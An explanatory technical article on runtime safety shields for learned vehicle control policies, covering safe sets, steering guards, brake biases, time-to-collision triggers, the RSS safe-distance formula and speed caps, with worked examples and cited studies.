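# Runtime safety shields for learned control policies: steering guards, brake bias, speed caps and synthesised shields

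## Learned control policies and runtime shields

A runtime safety shield sits between a learned control policy and the machine the policy controls. It checks each command before the machine carries it out, and changes or replaces commands that could cause harm. Researchers have built shields for cars, drones and other robots. Some are a few lines of hand-written code, such as a limit on how far the wheels may turn at a given speed. Others come from an algorithm, along with a proof that the machine will avoid states its designers ruled out, provided the model used in the proof is correct.

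### Why a good average is not enough

A control policy is a function that turns observations into control commands. For a car, the observation might include the speed, the position in the lane and the distances that a laser scanner measures. The command sets how far the front wheels turn and how hard the car accelerates or brakes. In a learned policy, a training algorithm chooses the parameters, usually the weights of a neural network. Imitation learning adjusts the network until its commands resemble those of a skilled driver in recorded situations. Reinforcement learning lets the network drive, mostly in simulation, and adjusts it to increase the reward it receives.

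The return of one drive is R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how the learner looks for the policy with the highest expected return. Expected return is an average over drives, so a policy that occasionally causes a disaster can still have the highest one. Suppose a faster way through a junction earns 2 extra points per trip but causes one more crash in every hundred trips, and each crash loses 100 points. The extra crashes subtract an average of 1 point per trip, which leaves a net gain of 1 point, so training favours the faster way.

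Measured policies show a similar gap. *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026) compared a range of learned drivers with a human expert in the driving simulator MetaDrive. The learned driver with the highest return averaged 384.56 points against the human's 388.16, a difference of less than one per cent. But it had 0.87 collisions or lane departures per episode, against 0.03 for the human, a difference that the returns alone would not have revealed. The 0.87 is a rough figure. Its standard deviation over five training runs was 1.47, so some runs must have produced much worse drivers than others.

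More training may narrow this gap, but training data contains few examples of rare situations. Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* that driving networks learn statistical patterns instead of the physical conditions for safe driving, so an agent with a strong benchmark score can still run a red light or brake too late behind another car. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) point out in *The Safety Filter* that a statistical assessment can miss the unlikely events that developers of self-driving cars call the "long tail", even when those events decide whether the system is viable. Policies also issue so many commands that even a low error rate can produce frequent errors. At ten commands a second, the rate in the MetaDrive comparison, a policy that errs once in ten thousand commands errs three or four times an hour,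 though most of those errors will do no damage.

### The control loop of one car

Suppose a car takes a steering command s, from −1 (full left) to +1 (full right), and a longitudinal command u. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues define u as throttle minus brake, each between 0 and 1, so u runs from −1 (full braking) to +1 (full throttle). Drivers don't need to press both pedals at once, so one number is enough for both, and a rule about speed or distance becomes an upper limit on u. On the physical scale from Wasif and colleagues, s = ±1 turns the wheels 0.35 radians (about 20 degrees), u = +1 accelerates the car at 2.5 m/s², and u = −1 brakes it at 4.0 m/s². We assume the car holds a constant speed at u = 0.

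The car goes through one cycle every tenth of a second:

1. The sensors deliver an observation o.
2. The policy π maps it to a proposed command, a = π(o) = (s, u).
3. The shield takes a, together with an estimate x of the car's state and surroundings, and outputs a command ã. If a is acceptable, ã equals a.
4. The steering and the pedals execute ã, the car and the traffic move, and the next observation arrives.

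Some systems mix a and ã before execution; Wasif and colleagues' system does so when a risk score is high. In either case, the policy's network can stay unchanged.

A shield's reliability depends on the source of its estimate x. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues take obstacle detections, a map of the scene and the planned path from the policy's own network, so they do not need a second perception system. But if the network misses a pedestrian, the shield may miss them too. They reduce this risk by also using radar to detect solid objects of any kind. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, describes the general problem that a filter sharing a corrupted camera stream or map with the planner can reproduce the planner's failure.

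### Safe sets, transforms and fallbacks

Whether a command is harmful depends on what can still happen after it. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) towards a barrier across the whole road. Full braking at 4.0 m/s² stops it in 10² / (2 × 4.0) = 12.5 metres, if the brakes act at once. If the car is still at that speed 10 metres from the barrier, it hasn't hit anything yet, but no command can prevent the collision.

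Hsu and colleagues distinguish safe states from states that are merely not failures. A safe set contains no failure states, and from every state in it, some command keeps the car in the set, so the car can stay there indefinitely. The largest safe set contains every state from which some sequence of commands can avoid failure indefinitely. Smaller safe sets are easy to find but may be useless. For example, in a static environment, all the collision-free states in which the car is stationary form a safe set, but a car restricted to that set can't move.

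If the barrier is instead 13 metres ahead and the speed is the same, the car is inside the safe set by half a metre. If the policy proposes u = 0, the car rolls one metre before the next cycle, and the remaining 12 metres are not enough to stop in, so the shield has to reject the command now. The same arithmetic shows that any u at or below about −0.5 keeps the car in the safe set for the next cycle, and any u clearly above that does not.

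A hand-written transform is a short, human-designed rule that maps a proposed command to a safer one, such as "If the gap is under 15 metres, lower u to −0.5 or less". Such a rule can make commands safer without keeping the car in the safe set. A car travelling at 10 m/s needs 25 metres to stop at half braking strength, so if the policy never commands harder braking, the car reaches the barrier at about 6.3 m/s under this rule. To keep the car in the safe set, the rule's distance and braking values must be calculated from the car's speed and braking capacity.

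The fallback is what the system does when the shield rejects the policy's command. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview, gives braking and landing as examples. Hsu and colleagues argue that every safety filter relies on some fallback, even if its designers never wrote one down, because a command is safe only if the system can still avoid harm afterwards. In the barrier example, the fallback was full braking. If it had been braking at half strength, the shield would have had to step in with 25 metres to go.

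### Acting before or after the choice

A shield can act before or after the policy chooses a command. Alshiekh and colleagues call the first kind preemptive and the second post-posed. A preemptive shield works out which commands are safe and restricts the policy to those. A post-posed shield lets a safe command pass and corrects an unsafe one. Other authors call the two kinds pre-shielding and post-shielding, or call the first action masking.

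With the barrier at 13 metres, a preemptive shield would restrict the policy to values of u from −1 to −0.5. The policy still chooses the final action, which suits learning, but it must be able to work within such a restriction. Several standard algorithms have versions that take a list of forbidden actions. A list works well for a game with a few moves but is awkward for a steering wheel, so Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, had to develop a form of masking for continuous commands.

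A post-posed shield would receive u = 0 and correct it, commonly by replacement or projection. Replacement substitutes a command that need not resemble the proposal, such as full braking. Projection returns the nearest command that satisfies all limits, here about −0.5. Projection disturbs the policy less, but here it uses up almost the whole safety margin. After one cycle at −0.5, the car has 12.01 metres left and needs 12.005 to stop, so it must brake fully from then on. Replacement with u = −1 would have kept the half metre in reserve.

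Alshiekh and colleagues observe that a post-posed shield works with a policy that has finished training, and that the policy needs no information about the shield. Training with the shield is more complicated, because when the shield replaces a command, the reward results from a command the policy did not choose. The designers can penalise the rejected command or give it the reward its replacement earned. With either method, the finished policy may still propose unsafe commands, so the shield has to stay on.

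### Penalties, alarms and planners

Three other safety measures resemble a shield. The first is a penalty for unsafe behaviour in the reward, which shapes the policy during training but cannot stop a command later. Krasowski and colleagues note that the reward may omit something that the agent then exploits, and that even a correct reward gives no assurance in situations unlike those of training. The MetaDrive driver with 0.87 violations per episode had trained with dense penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. An advantage of penalties is that they need no explicit model of the car or its surroundings. Designers can also combine penalties with a shield so that the shield has to make fewer corrections.

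A warning monitor detects danger and reports it. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, states that an alarm cannot prevent an unsafe action unless some component has the authority to intervene. A driver who needs one second to react to an alarm travels 10 of the 13 metres before touching the brake. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, therefore require an enforcer to correct unsafe choices as well as detect them.

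Finally, a rule-based planner can replace the learned policy altogether. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues contrast their guard with one such planner, PDM-Lite, and leave route choice and ordinary driving to the network. In practice, the distinction between a shield and a planner can blur, because a shield that overrides every second command is doing much of the driving. Where interventions are rare, the division of labour is useful because engineers can verify a small component even if the policy is far too complex to verify. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) puts the usual lag between a new control method and the techniques to verify it at years to decades.

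### Where the word comes from

The formal work on shields goes back to computer security, where Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) characterised the policies that a mechanism can enforce by watching a program step by step and terminating it before a violation. Termination does not work for a circuit that must produce an output at every tick. In *Shield Synthesis* (2015), Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues therefore used an algorithm to construct a small component that corrects a hardware design's wrong outputs immediately and changes them as little as possible. Their example was a traffic-light controller that must never show green to both roads. Alshiekh and colleagues applied shields to reinforcement learning in a 2017 paper that appeared at the AAAI conference in 2018. They added an abstract model of the environment, so that a shield could slow a car long before it reached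 a cliff. The Simplex architecture in control engineering is closely related. It has a verified baseline controller that takes over from a high-performance one when safety is threatened, as *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes.

In formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems, "shield" has kept its strict meaning. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* treats provable guarantees as essential to a shield and expects designers to compute it from a formal specification and a model. The exact term for this is "synthesised shield". In much of robotics, the word means any filter on commands. *SEO* (2023), a paper on energy use in neural controllers, describes a "controller shield" that corrects steering angles near an obstacle, and *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) uses the word for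 a command filter fitted to each type of robot. A proof about a synthesised shield does not apply to a hand-written rule just because both are called shields.

The phrase "steering guard, brake bias, speed cap" comes from a January 2026 paper by Wasif and colleagues, who call their system RAIL. They use "shield" in the broad sense, offering the three as examples of interpretable shields, and give no formula for any of them.

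## Steering guards: limits on how far and how fast the wheels turn

Engineers have published several steering guards in detail. Most need only the car's speed and the last command it executed, so they are easy to test, but they have no information about where the road goes or what is on it.

### Angle, torque and rate

The simplest guard clips the steering command to a fixed range. If the policy proposes a command s, the guard outputs the closest value to s between −s_max and +s_max. With s_max = 0.3, a proposal of 0.8 becomes 0.3, and a proposal of −0.1 passes unchanged.

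The maximum can apply to the wheel angle, which limits how sharply the car turns. It can instead apply to the torque, the twisting force from the steering motor, which limits how hard a driver has to pull to overrule the motor. With a torque limit, the resulting angle also depends on the tyres and the road.

A rate limit caps how much the steering command can change from one cycle to the next. If the limit is 0.1 per cycle and the last command was 0, a proposal of 0.8 becomes 0.1. The guard must measure the change from the last command the car executed. If it used the policy's last proposal instead, a second consecutive proposal of 0.8 would pass unchanged because it equals the first.

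The maximum angle and the rate limit cover different faults. The wheels could swing from the left limit to the right limit in a single cycle if there were only a maximum, or turn gradually to full lock if there were only a rate limit. A fixed maximum also suits only one speed, because a wheel angle that is normal in a car park would send a car off the road on a motorway. A third form of guard therefore lowers the maximum as speed rises.

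### How the limit depends on speed

The usual derivation starts from the kinematic bicycle model, which merges the two wheels of each axle into one and assumes that the tyres never slip sideways. Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort by Construction*, give the rate at which the car's heading turns as

ω = v tan δ / L,

where v is the speed, δ the angle of the front wheels and L the wheelbase, the distance between the axles. The lateral (sideways) acceleration is the speed times this rate:

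a = vω = v² tan δ / L ≈ v²δ / L.

The last step holds for small angles in radians. If the lateral acceleration may not exceed A, the wheel angle has to satisfy

|δ| ≤ A L / v².

Doubling the speed cuts the permitted steering angle to a quarter. The steering rate can be limited in the same way. At constant speed, lateral jerk (the rate of change of lateral acceleration) is about v² / L times the steering rate, so a jerk limit J allows a steering rate of at most J L / v².

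The table shows both limits for A = 3 m/s², J = 5 m/s³ and L = 2.8 m. Full lock is 0.35 radians, as in the example car of the previous section.

| Speed | Largest wheel angle | Share of full lock | Tightest possible bend (radius) | Largest steering rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 4.8° | 24% | 33 m | 8.0° per second |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 1.2° | 6% | 133 m | 2.0° per second |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 0.5° | 3% | 300 m | 0.9° per second |

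Below about 5 m/s the formula's limit is beyond full lock, so the guard has no effect. At 20 m/s the guard removes 94% of the steering range, because the tyres would slide long before the wheels reached full lock. Full lock at that speed would require a lateral acceleration of 52 m/s², over five times gravity.

### Rule R5 and its floor

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues use this limit as the only steering rule, R5, in their guard for a trained driving network:

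s_max = max(A L / (g_s v²), s_floor).

The factor g_s converts a steering command into a wheel angle, so for the example car it would be 0.35 radians. The guard clips the policy's command to ±s_max. The paper gives no values for A, g_s or the floor, and it reports test results only for all five of the guard's rules together, so the effect of R5 alone is unknown.

The floor stops the steering range from shrinking almost to nothing at high speed. But the rule takes the larger of two numbers, so whenever the floor applies, it permits more lateral acceleration than A. If s_floor is 0.1, or 2° of wheel angle on the example car, the floor applies above about 15.5 m/s (56 km/h). At 20 m/s it permits 5 m/s² instead of 3, and at 30 m/s it permits 11 m/s², which is more than gravitational acceleration and more than ordinary tyres can deliver.

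This may never matter in a town, because another of the guard's rules holds the car to an urban speed limit. On a motorway, the same floor would remove most of the protection. Lowering the floor doesn't help much, because a floor low enough to keep the car within A at its top speed would never take effect.

### openpilot's limits

openpilot is an open-source driver-assistance system from the company comma. It steers and controls the speed of ordinary production cars while a human supervises. The steering comes from a learned policy, and comma has gradually removed the hand-written code around it. *openpilot 0.10* (2025) dropped the last hand-coded trajectory optimiser from steering, which until then had still supervised the model in training. The policy in *openpilot 0.11* (2026) learned to drive entirely inside a simulator that is itself a neural network.

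An older comma post, *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, explains that every command passes through the panda, a small real-time computer between openpilot and the car's own network. Firmware on the panda enforces the steering limits, so openpilot's functional safety does not depend on its neural network, which developers can change freely. According to comma's *opendbc* documentation, the firmware starts in a silent mode in which it sends the car nothing, and each supported car variant has its own tests. The checks only compare numbers with thresholds, so, as *openpilot 0.11* points out, the tests can concentrate on values near each threshold. comma also uses mutation testing, planting faults in the safety code to see whether the tests catch them.

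comma's current *Safety* page sets two main requirements. The driver must be able to retake control immediately with the brake pedal or the cancel button, and the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react. For the second requirement, comma follows two international standards, ISO 11270 for lane keeping and ISO 15622 for adaptive cruise control. The lane-keeping standard, ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2014), forbids a lane-keeping system to cause more than 3 m/s² of lateral acceleration. It also recommends keeping lateral jerk, averaged over half a second, to 5 m/s³.

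Some cars accept a torque command and others an angle. For the angle-controlled cars, *openpilot 0.9.9* (2025) introduced a guard that sets the same maximum lateral acceleration and jerk at every speed, which is the principle behind the table above. Teslas got the guard first, and comma planned to extend it to Toyota, Ford and Nissan models with angle control.

The *Safety* page translates the lateral limits into a reaction time, with the car needing 0.9 seconds to move 1 metre sideways at maximum actuation. It doesn't show the calculation, but the result can be reproduced from the ISO numbers. An average jerk of 5 m/s³ over half a second lets the lateral acceleration change by 2.5 m/s², even all at once. In the worst case, the acceleration jumps to 2.5 m/s², stays there for half a second and then rises to 3 m/s², which moves the car 1 metre in 0.88 seconds.

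A 1.8-metre-wide car in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres on each side. In the worst case, it reaches the lane line after only about 0.8 seconds. A driver who needs one second to react starts correcting when the car is 1.3 metres off course. The limit gives an attentive driver a good chance of recovering from a wrong command, but it does not keep the car in its lane.

The design also assumes that a human is ready to take over. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* states that in a level 2 system, which a driver supervises at all times, "doing nothing is always a safe option". Without the driver this would be false, because a car cornering at 3 m/s² drifts 1 metre off its path in about 0.8 seconds if its wheels suddenly straighten, slightly faster than under the worst steering command the limits allow. ISO requires a lane-keeping action to fade out smoothly when the system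 goes to stand-by, and the driver must be able to override it at any time by turning the wheel. A driverless car with openpilot's limits would need some other fallback.

### Clipping and rescaling

A guard can clip the policy's commands or rescale their whole range so that every choice falls within the limits. Rothenhäusler and colleagues compared the two methods in PufferDrive, a simulator that replays road layouts and traffic scenes recorded by Waymo. Every tenth of a second, their policy picks one of 91 actions from a grid of 7 accelerations and 13 steering rates. They limited acceleration and jerk, both lengthwise and sideways, using one of two profiles. The "aggressive" profile reflects the extremes of observed human driving, and the tighter "normal" profile reflects what seated passengers tolerate.

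At each step, their method computes a rectangle of accelerations and steering rates that keep the car within the profile. The clipped version moves any action that falls outside the rectangle to its edge. The adaptive version spreads all 91 actions across the rectangle, and where possible the middle action repeats the car's previous action. In both versions, the policy receives the edges of the rectangle as input. They trained each version by reinforcement learning for 2 billion steps on 80,000 scenes and repeated this with three random seeds. They then tested on 10,000 new scenes, each 9.1 seconds long.

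| Limits | Method | Reached goal | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fixed grid | 98.74% | 0.48% | 0.25% |
| Aggressive | Clipped | 96.77% | 1.68% | 0.80% |
| Aggressive | Adaptive | 96.89% | 1.65% | 0.71% |
| Normal | Clipped | 92.51% | 2.12% | 1.22% |
| Normal | Adaptive | 92.73% | 2.27% | 1.15% |

The adaptive version did better than clipping in five of the six comparisons, but by small margins. Clipping did better only on collisions under the normal profile, by 0.15 percentage points, which is far more than the variation between runs. Rothenhäusler and colleagues conclude that adaptive mapping helps mainly with safety-critical manoeuvres. The figures for leaving the road support this, but the collision figures are mixed.

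They attribute the weakness of clipping to "grid collapse". Suppose the 13 steering rates run from −0.6 to +0.6 radians per second in steps of 0.1. At 20 m/s, the jerk limit in the earlier example permits at most 0.035 radians per second. Clipping leaves the zero rate unchanged and turns the other twelve into +0.035 or −0.035, so the policy can only hold the wheels still or turn them as fast as the limit allows. The adaptive version still offers 13 different rates, about 0.006 apart, but the same action now produces different steering rates at different speeds, which the policy has to learn.

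This problem comes more from coarse grids than from clipping itself. A policy that outputs any number between −1 and +1 can still choose small values under a clipping guard. Rescaling also makes little sense for a trained policy, because it would change every command, including the harmless ones.

The difference between having limits and none is much larger. Even under the aggressive profile, collisions more than tripled, from 0.48% to at least 1.65%. Rothenhäusler and colleagues nevertheless call the loss in performance small, because the share of cars that reached their goal fell by only about two percentage points, from 98.74% to just under 97%. The policy without limits also owed part of its low collision rate to last-second manoeuvres. It broke the aggressive limits on more than a quarter of steps, and its worst jerk was about 46 times the limit. The simulated tyres never slip, so some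 of those manoeuvres might fail in a real car. The limits also restrict braking, so the experiment does not show how many of the extra collisions come from the steering limits.

### A swerve the guard forbids

Suppose the example car is travelling at 20 m/s when a stationary obstacle appears 20 metres ahead, and the car must move 2 metres sideways to miss it. Tyres on a dry road might deliver 7 m/s² of lateral acceleration. If the wheels turned at once, the car would be clear after about 15 metres. Under the ISO limits, it needs more than 24 metres, even with the most abrupt start they permit. If it stays in its lane and brakes at the full 4.0 m/s², it hits the obstacle at about 15 m/s.

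A larger A would permit the swerve, and Rothenhäusler and colleagues note that designers can choose a looser profile. But a larger A would also let a faulty policy swerve just as hard into oncoming traffic. A guard that receives only the speed and the steering command cannot distinguish these cases. It would also need the positions of obstacles, which would make it depend on perception.

The loss is smaller for openpilot because comma leaves emergency swerves to the driver. Its *Limitations* page warns that the system may not steer around stopped vehicles, construction barriers, pedestrians or animals. A driverless car has no driver to take over, so its designers have to weigh the unwanted swerves a steering limit prevents against the emergency swerves it rules out.

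### A drift the guard permits

If the policy misjudges the lane and holds the wheels 0.1° to the left on a straight road at 20 m/s, the car crosses the lane line after about 2.6 seconds. The angle is a twelfth of the permitted limit and produces a lateral acceleration of only 0.25 m/s², so the guard never acts. No reasonable value of A would prevent this, because a car needs corrections of this size all the time.

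To catch the drift, a guard needs to know the car's position in the lane. ISO defines the time to line crossing, in its simplest form, as the distance to the line divided by the speed towards it. Two seconds into the drift, the car is 0.35 metres from the line and moving towards it at 0.5 m/s, so it has about 0.7 seconds left. The guard could start to steer back when this time falls below a threshold.

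Voros, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a lane-keeping filter in a full-size car on a test track. A human driver deliberately tried to steer out of the lane, and the filter intervened just enough to prevent it, without sudden jumps in lateral acceleration or jerk. The researchers left it to separate decision logic to judge whether a driver means to leave the lane. Such a filter can stop a drift that a steering limit permits, but not if it relies on the same wrong estimate of lane position as the policy.

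### Slippery roads and tight bends

The limit A works only if the tyres have enough grip to supply that acceleration. A National Academies Press review explains that, in road design, lateral acceleration equals a side friction factor f times gravity. An acceleration of 3 m/s² therefore needs an f of about 0.31. On packed snow with f = 0.2, the tyres can supply only 2 m/s². The wheel limit at 20 m/s should then be 0.8°, but the guard still permits 1.2°, so the car may slide.

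A wet road can cause the same problem less obviously. With f = 0.45 the tyres can supply about 4.4 m/s², enough for cornering at 3 m/s² or braking at 4.0 m/s². Because the two forces act at right angles, doing both at once takes 5 m/s². Two commands that are safe separately can therefore exceed the grip together. According to another National Academies Press text on road curves, the load on each tyre also shifts as a vehicle turns and brakes, so skidding or rollover, especially of trucks, can begin earlier than a simple calculation suggests.

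The kinematic bicycle model leaves out tyre slip, so it cannot predict any of this. comma's *Source code for selfdrive.controls.lib.vehicle_model* uses it only at 0.1 m/s and below, and at higher speeds uses a model that includes tyre slip and the sideways tilt of the road. Even so, *Limitations* lists slippery and steeply banked roads among the conditions in which openpilot may not work as intended.

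A steering guard can also cause a lane departure on a dry road. A bend with a radius of 100 metres requires a lateral acceleration of 4 m/s² at 20 m/s. If the policy steers correctly, a guard with A = 3 m/s² reduces the wheel angle, and the car runs wide and crosses the outer line about 1.3 seconds later. At 17 m/s the same bend would be within the limit, but the car has to slow down before the bend, and a steering guard does not control the brakes.

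## Brake bias and speed caps: limits on acceleration and speed

Brake biases and speed caps act on the longitudinal command u, which a steering guard does not change. A brake bias shifts u towards braking. A speed cap sets the highest speed the situation allows and lowers u when the car would exceed it.

### Three forms of brake bias

"Brake bias" could describe at least three rules. An offset subtracts a fixed amount b from the policy's command. A ceiling lowers any command above c to c. A replacement discards the command and brakes fully. The table compares them for b = 0.5 and c = −0.5.

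| Policy asks for | Offset | Ceiling | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.8 (strong acceleration) | +0.3 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 0 (constant speed) | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| −0.7 (firm braking) | −1 | −0.7 | −1 |

The offset helps least when the policy is most wrong. If the policy outputs +0.8, the example car still accelerates at 0.75 m/s² with the offset, whereas the ceiling makes it brake at 2 m/s². No offset below 1 can stop the car from accelerating when the policy commands full throttle. A policy that holds a target speed may also cancel the offset, even when working correctly, because it increases the throttle as the car slows. When the policy is already braking firmly, the offset adds braking that may be unnecessary.

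A ceiling guarantees a minimum of braking and allows harder braking. Ceilings are also easy to combine, since the lowest one satisfies them all. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues build all four of their longitudinal rules this way. Full replacement gives the shortest stopping distance, but it brakes violently for a hazard that may be minor or nonexistent. With a ceiling, the designer still has to decide how low to set it and when to apply it.

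### Time to collision

Time to collision (TTC) is the time left before two road users collide if both keep moving as they are. For a car approaching something in its lane, TTC equals the gap divided by the closing speed. A car travelling at 10 m/s towards a barrier 30 metres away has a TTC of 3 seconds.

Automatic emergency braking commonly acts when the TTC falls below a fixed threshold, usually about 2 seconds according to *Development and Simulation-based Testing of a 5G-Connected Intersection AEB System* (2021). At high speed, this can leave too little distance to stop, because the braking distance v²/(2a) grows with the square of speed, while the distance covered in 2 seconds grows only in proportion to speed. The table shows this for a stationary obstacle and braking at 4 m/s², with no reaction delay.

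| Speed | Distance left at TTC = 2 s | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 10 m | 3.1 m | Stops 6.9 m short |
| 10 m/s | 20 m | 12.5 m | Stops 7.5 m short |
| 16 m/s | 32 m | 32 m | Just stops |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 50 m | Hits at 8.9 m/s |
| 30 m/s | 60 m | 112.5 m | Hits at 20.5 m/s |

Above 16 m/s (58 km/h), the threshold triggers braking too late. A half-second delay lowers that speed to 12 m/s. At 5 m/s, the car starts braking more than three times as far away as necessary, so it may brake for a pedestrian who would have moved out of the way in time. The minimum sufficient threshold is v/(2a) plus the reaction time, so it changes with speed. The same 2021 paper describes a version that raises the threshold on slippery roads to account for weaker braking, but it still ignores speed.

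A designer can also compare the distance to the crash directly with the stopping distance. The trigger in *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025), a study of cars that warn each other by radio, requires the first to be no greater than the second. It also requires the TTC to be below a limit such as 2 seconds, because the earlier the car brakes, the more likely it is that the danger would have passed anyway. At high speed, this limit can delay braking until it is too late to avoid the crash completely. At 20 m/s, the example car needs 50 metres to stop, but a 2-second limit prevents it from braking until it is 40 metres from the crash.

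The brake threat number is another measure. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) uses a version that accounts for how hard the car can brake and how quickly braking can build up. A value of 0 means no threat, and above 1 the car cannot avoid a collision by braking. For a stationary obstacle and instant braking, the number is v²/(2ad), where v is the car's speed, a is its maximum deceleration and d is the gap. With a limit of 0.8, a car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 4 m/s² would start braking 62.5 metres from the obstacle, which leaves it some braking capacity in reserve.

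TTC also misses the danger of following too closely. Two cars 5 metres apart, both travelling at 30 m/s, have infinite TTC because the gap isn't closing, but if the front car brakes, the rear driver has almost no time to respond.

### The safe distance in RSS

Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, handles this case by assuming that the front car may brake at any moment. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, define the smallest safe gap between a rear car at speed v_r and a front car at speed v_f as

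d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a_acc ρ² + (v_r + a_acc ρ)² / (2 b_rear) − v_f² / (2 b_front),

or zero if the result is negative. The terms are:

- **v_r ρ** is the distance the rear car covers at its present speed during its response time ρ.
- **½ a_acc ρ²** is the extra distance if it accelerates at its maximum, a_acc, throughout that time.
- **(v_r + a_acc ρ)² / (2 b_rear)** is its braking distance from the speed it has then reached. b_rear is the least braking the rear car must apply.
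- **v_f² / (2 b_front)** is how far the front car travels before it stops. b_front is the hardest braking the rear car has to expect from it.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a_acc = 2.5 m/s², b_rear = 4 m/s² and b_front = 8 m/s². The gap must be at least 10 + 0.31 + 56.45 − 25 ≈ 41.8 metres, or about two seconds of travel at that speed.

When the gap becomes smaller than d_min, RSS prescribes a "proper response". The rear car may accelerate by at most a_acc during the response time, and must then brake by at least b_rear until the gap is safe again. The front car must not brake harder than b_front. These rules prevent a collision because the gap must shrink to d_min before the cars can collide, and at that point it is still large enough for the proper response to succeed. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked this argument with a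 theorem prover. Its central property is that the rear car's stopping point always lies behind the front car's.

The safe gap depends heavily on the parameters. If b_front is 6 instead of 8, the gap in the example falls from 42 to 33 metres. If b_front is infinite, the rear car has to treat every car ahead as a stationary object and keep 67 metres away. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the rear car cannot know how well the front car brakes. A high b_front covers more real cases but stops traffic from flowing normally, so they want regulators to choose the value.

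The safe gap also depends on road conditions. *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces b_rear with the smaller of the brakes' limit and μg, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravitational acceleration. In its simulations, μ is 0.8 on dry roads, 0.4 on wet roads and 0.2 on snow. On snow the example car can brake at only 2 m/s², and the safe gap grows from 42 to about 100 metres. The formula still uses 8 m/s² for the front car's braking, which that car could reach only on a cleared patch of road. If snow limited both cars equally, about 23 metres would be enough.

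### Rule R1 of the neuro-symbolic guard

A safe distance becomes a shield once a rule decides which object it applies to and converts it into a limit on u. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues do this in four steps with R1, the central rule of their guard:

1. **Planned path.** The rule joins the waypoints that the policy intends to drive through into a line.
2. **Corridor.** It counts an object as a threat only if the object lies within a certain distance of that line. A fixed box in front of the car would also catch parked cars at the kerb and, on curves, oncoming traffic in the other lane.
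3. **Two sensor channels.** One channel takes objects that the camera has classified and adds their speed from radar. The other uses radar alone to find solid objects of any kind, such as an animal or debris that the camera network never learned to recognise. R1 adopts the stricter result.
4. **Bound on the command.** The rule calculates a safe distance, finds the highest speed from which the car can still brake within the actual gap, and turns this into a ceiling on u.

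For an object that is stationary or moving the same way, the safe distance is

d_safe = v² / (2 b) − v_obj² / (2 b_obj) + v δ,

where v and v_obj are the two speeds, b and b_obj the assumed braking rates, and δ the delay before the brakes act. This is the RSS distance without the terms for acceleration during the delay. R1 can largely do without them because it blocks positive throttle whenever something on the path is not clearly pulling away. At very short range an emergency limit takes over, and if a confirmed object briefly vanishes from the sensors, the rule does not release the car at once.

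For an oncoming object, the rule replaces v with the closing speed w and includes no term for the other car's braking, so d_safe = w² / (2 b) + w δ. With no delay, this distance is just enough if the oncoming car keeps its speed until the guarded car has stopped and then brakes equally hard. If the oncoming car never brakes, stopping the guarded car will not prevent the collision.

The corridor makes R1 depend on the policy. When the policy's waypoints lead around an object, R1 narrows the corridor to avoid blocking the manoeuvre. But R5, the guard's steering rule, may limit steering so much that the car cannot follow the planned path. R1 would then have relaxed its limit for a manoeuvre that the car never completes, leaving only the emergency limit.

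### From a distance to a speed cap

The stopping-distance formula also gives the highest safe speed for a known distance. If a car has d metres available, its braking distance v²/(2a) may not exceed d, which gives

v = √(2ad).

With a = 4 m/s² and d = 20 m, the cap is √160 = 12.6 m/s (46 km/h). During a reaction time ρ the car travels another vρ metres, so the condition becomes vρ + v²/(2a) ≤ d. The cap is the positive solution of this quadratic:

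v = −aρ + √(a²ρ² + 2ad).

Half a second of reaction time reduces the cap to 10.8 m/s, and one second reduces it to 9.3 m/s. The next table gives caps for other distances, with Yang and colleagues' friction coefficient of 0.2 for snow.

| Distance available | 4 m/s², no delay | 4 m/s², 0.5 s delay | Snow, 0.5 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 8.9 m/s | 7.2 m/s | 5.4 m/s |
| 20 m | 12.6 m/s | 10.8 m/s | 7.9 m/s |
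| 50 m | 20.0 m/s | 18.1 m/s | 13.1 m/s |
| 100 m | 28.3 m/s | 26.4 m/s | 18.9 m/s |

Four times the distance permits only about twice the speed.

If a car only has to slow to a speed v₁ at a point d metres ahead, rather than stop, the cap is √(v₁² + 2ad). The 100-metre bend from the steering-guard example allows 17.3 m/s, so a car travelling at 20 m/s must start braking 12.5 metres before it. Yang and colleagues' controller also takes the coming curve into account, penalising speeds that would use up too much grip there. The penalty starts at a lower speed when the road is slippery.

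### Caps for what the car cannot see

The distance rules in RSS and R1 apply to objects the sensors have found. A speed cap can also protect the car from a stationary object that is out of view, if d is the length of road the sensors have confirmed is clear.

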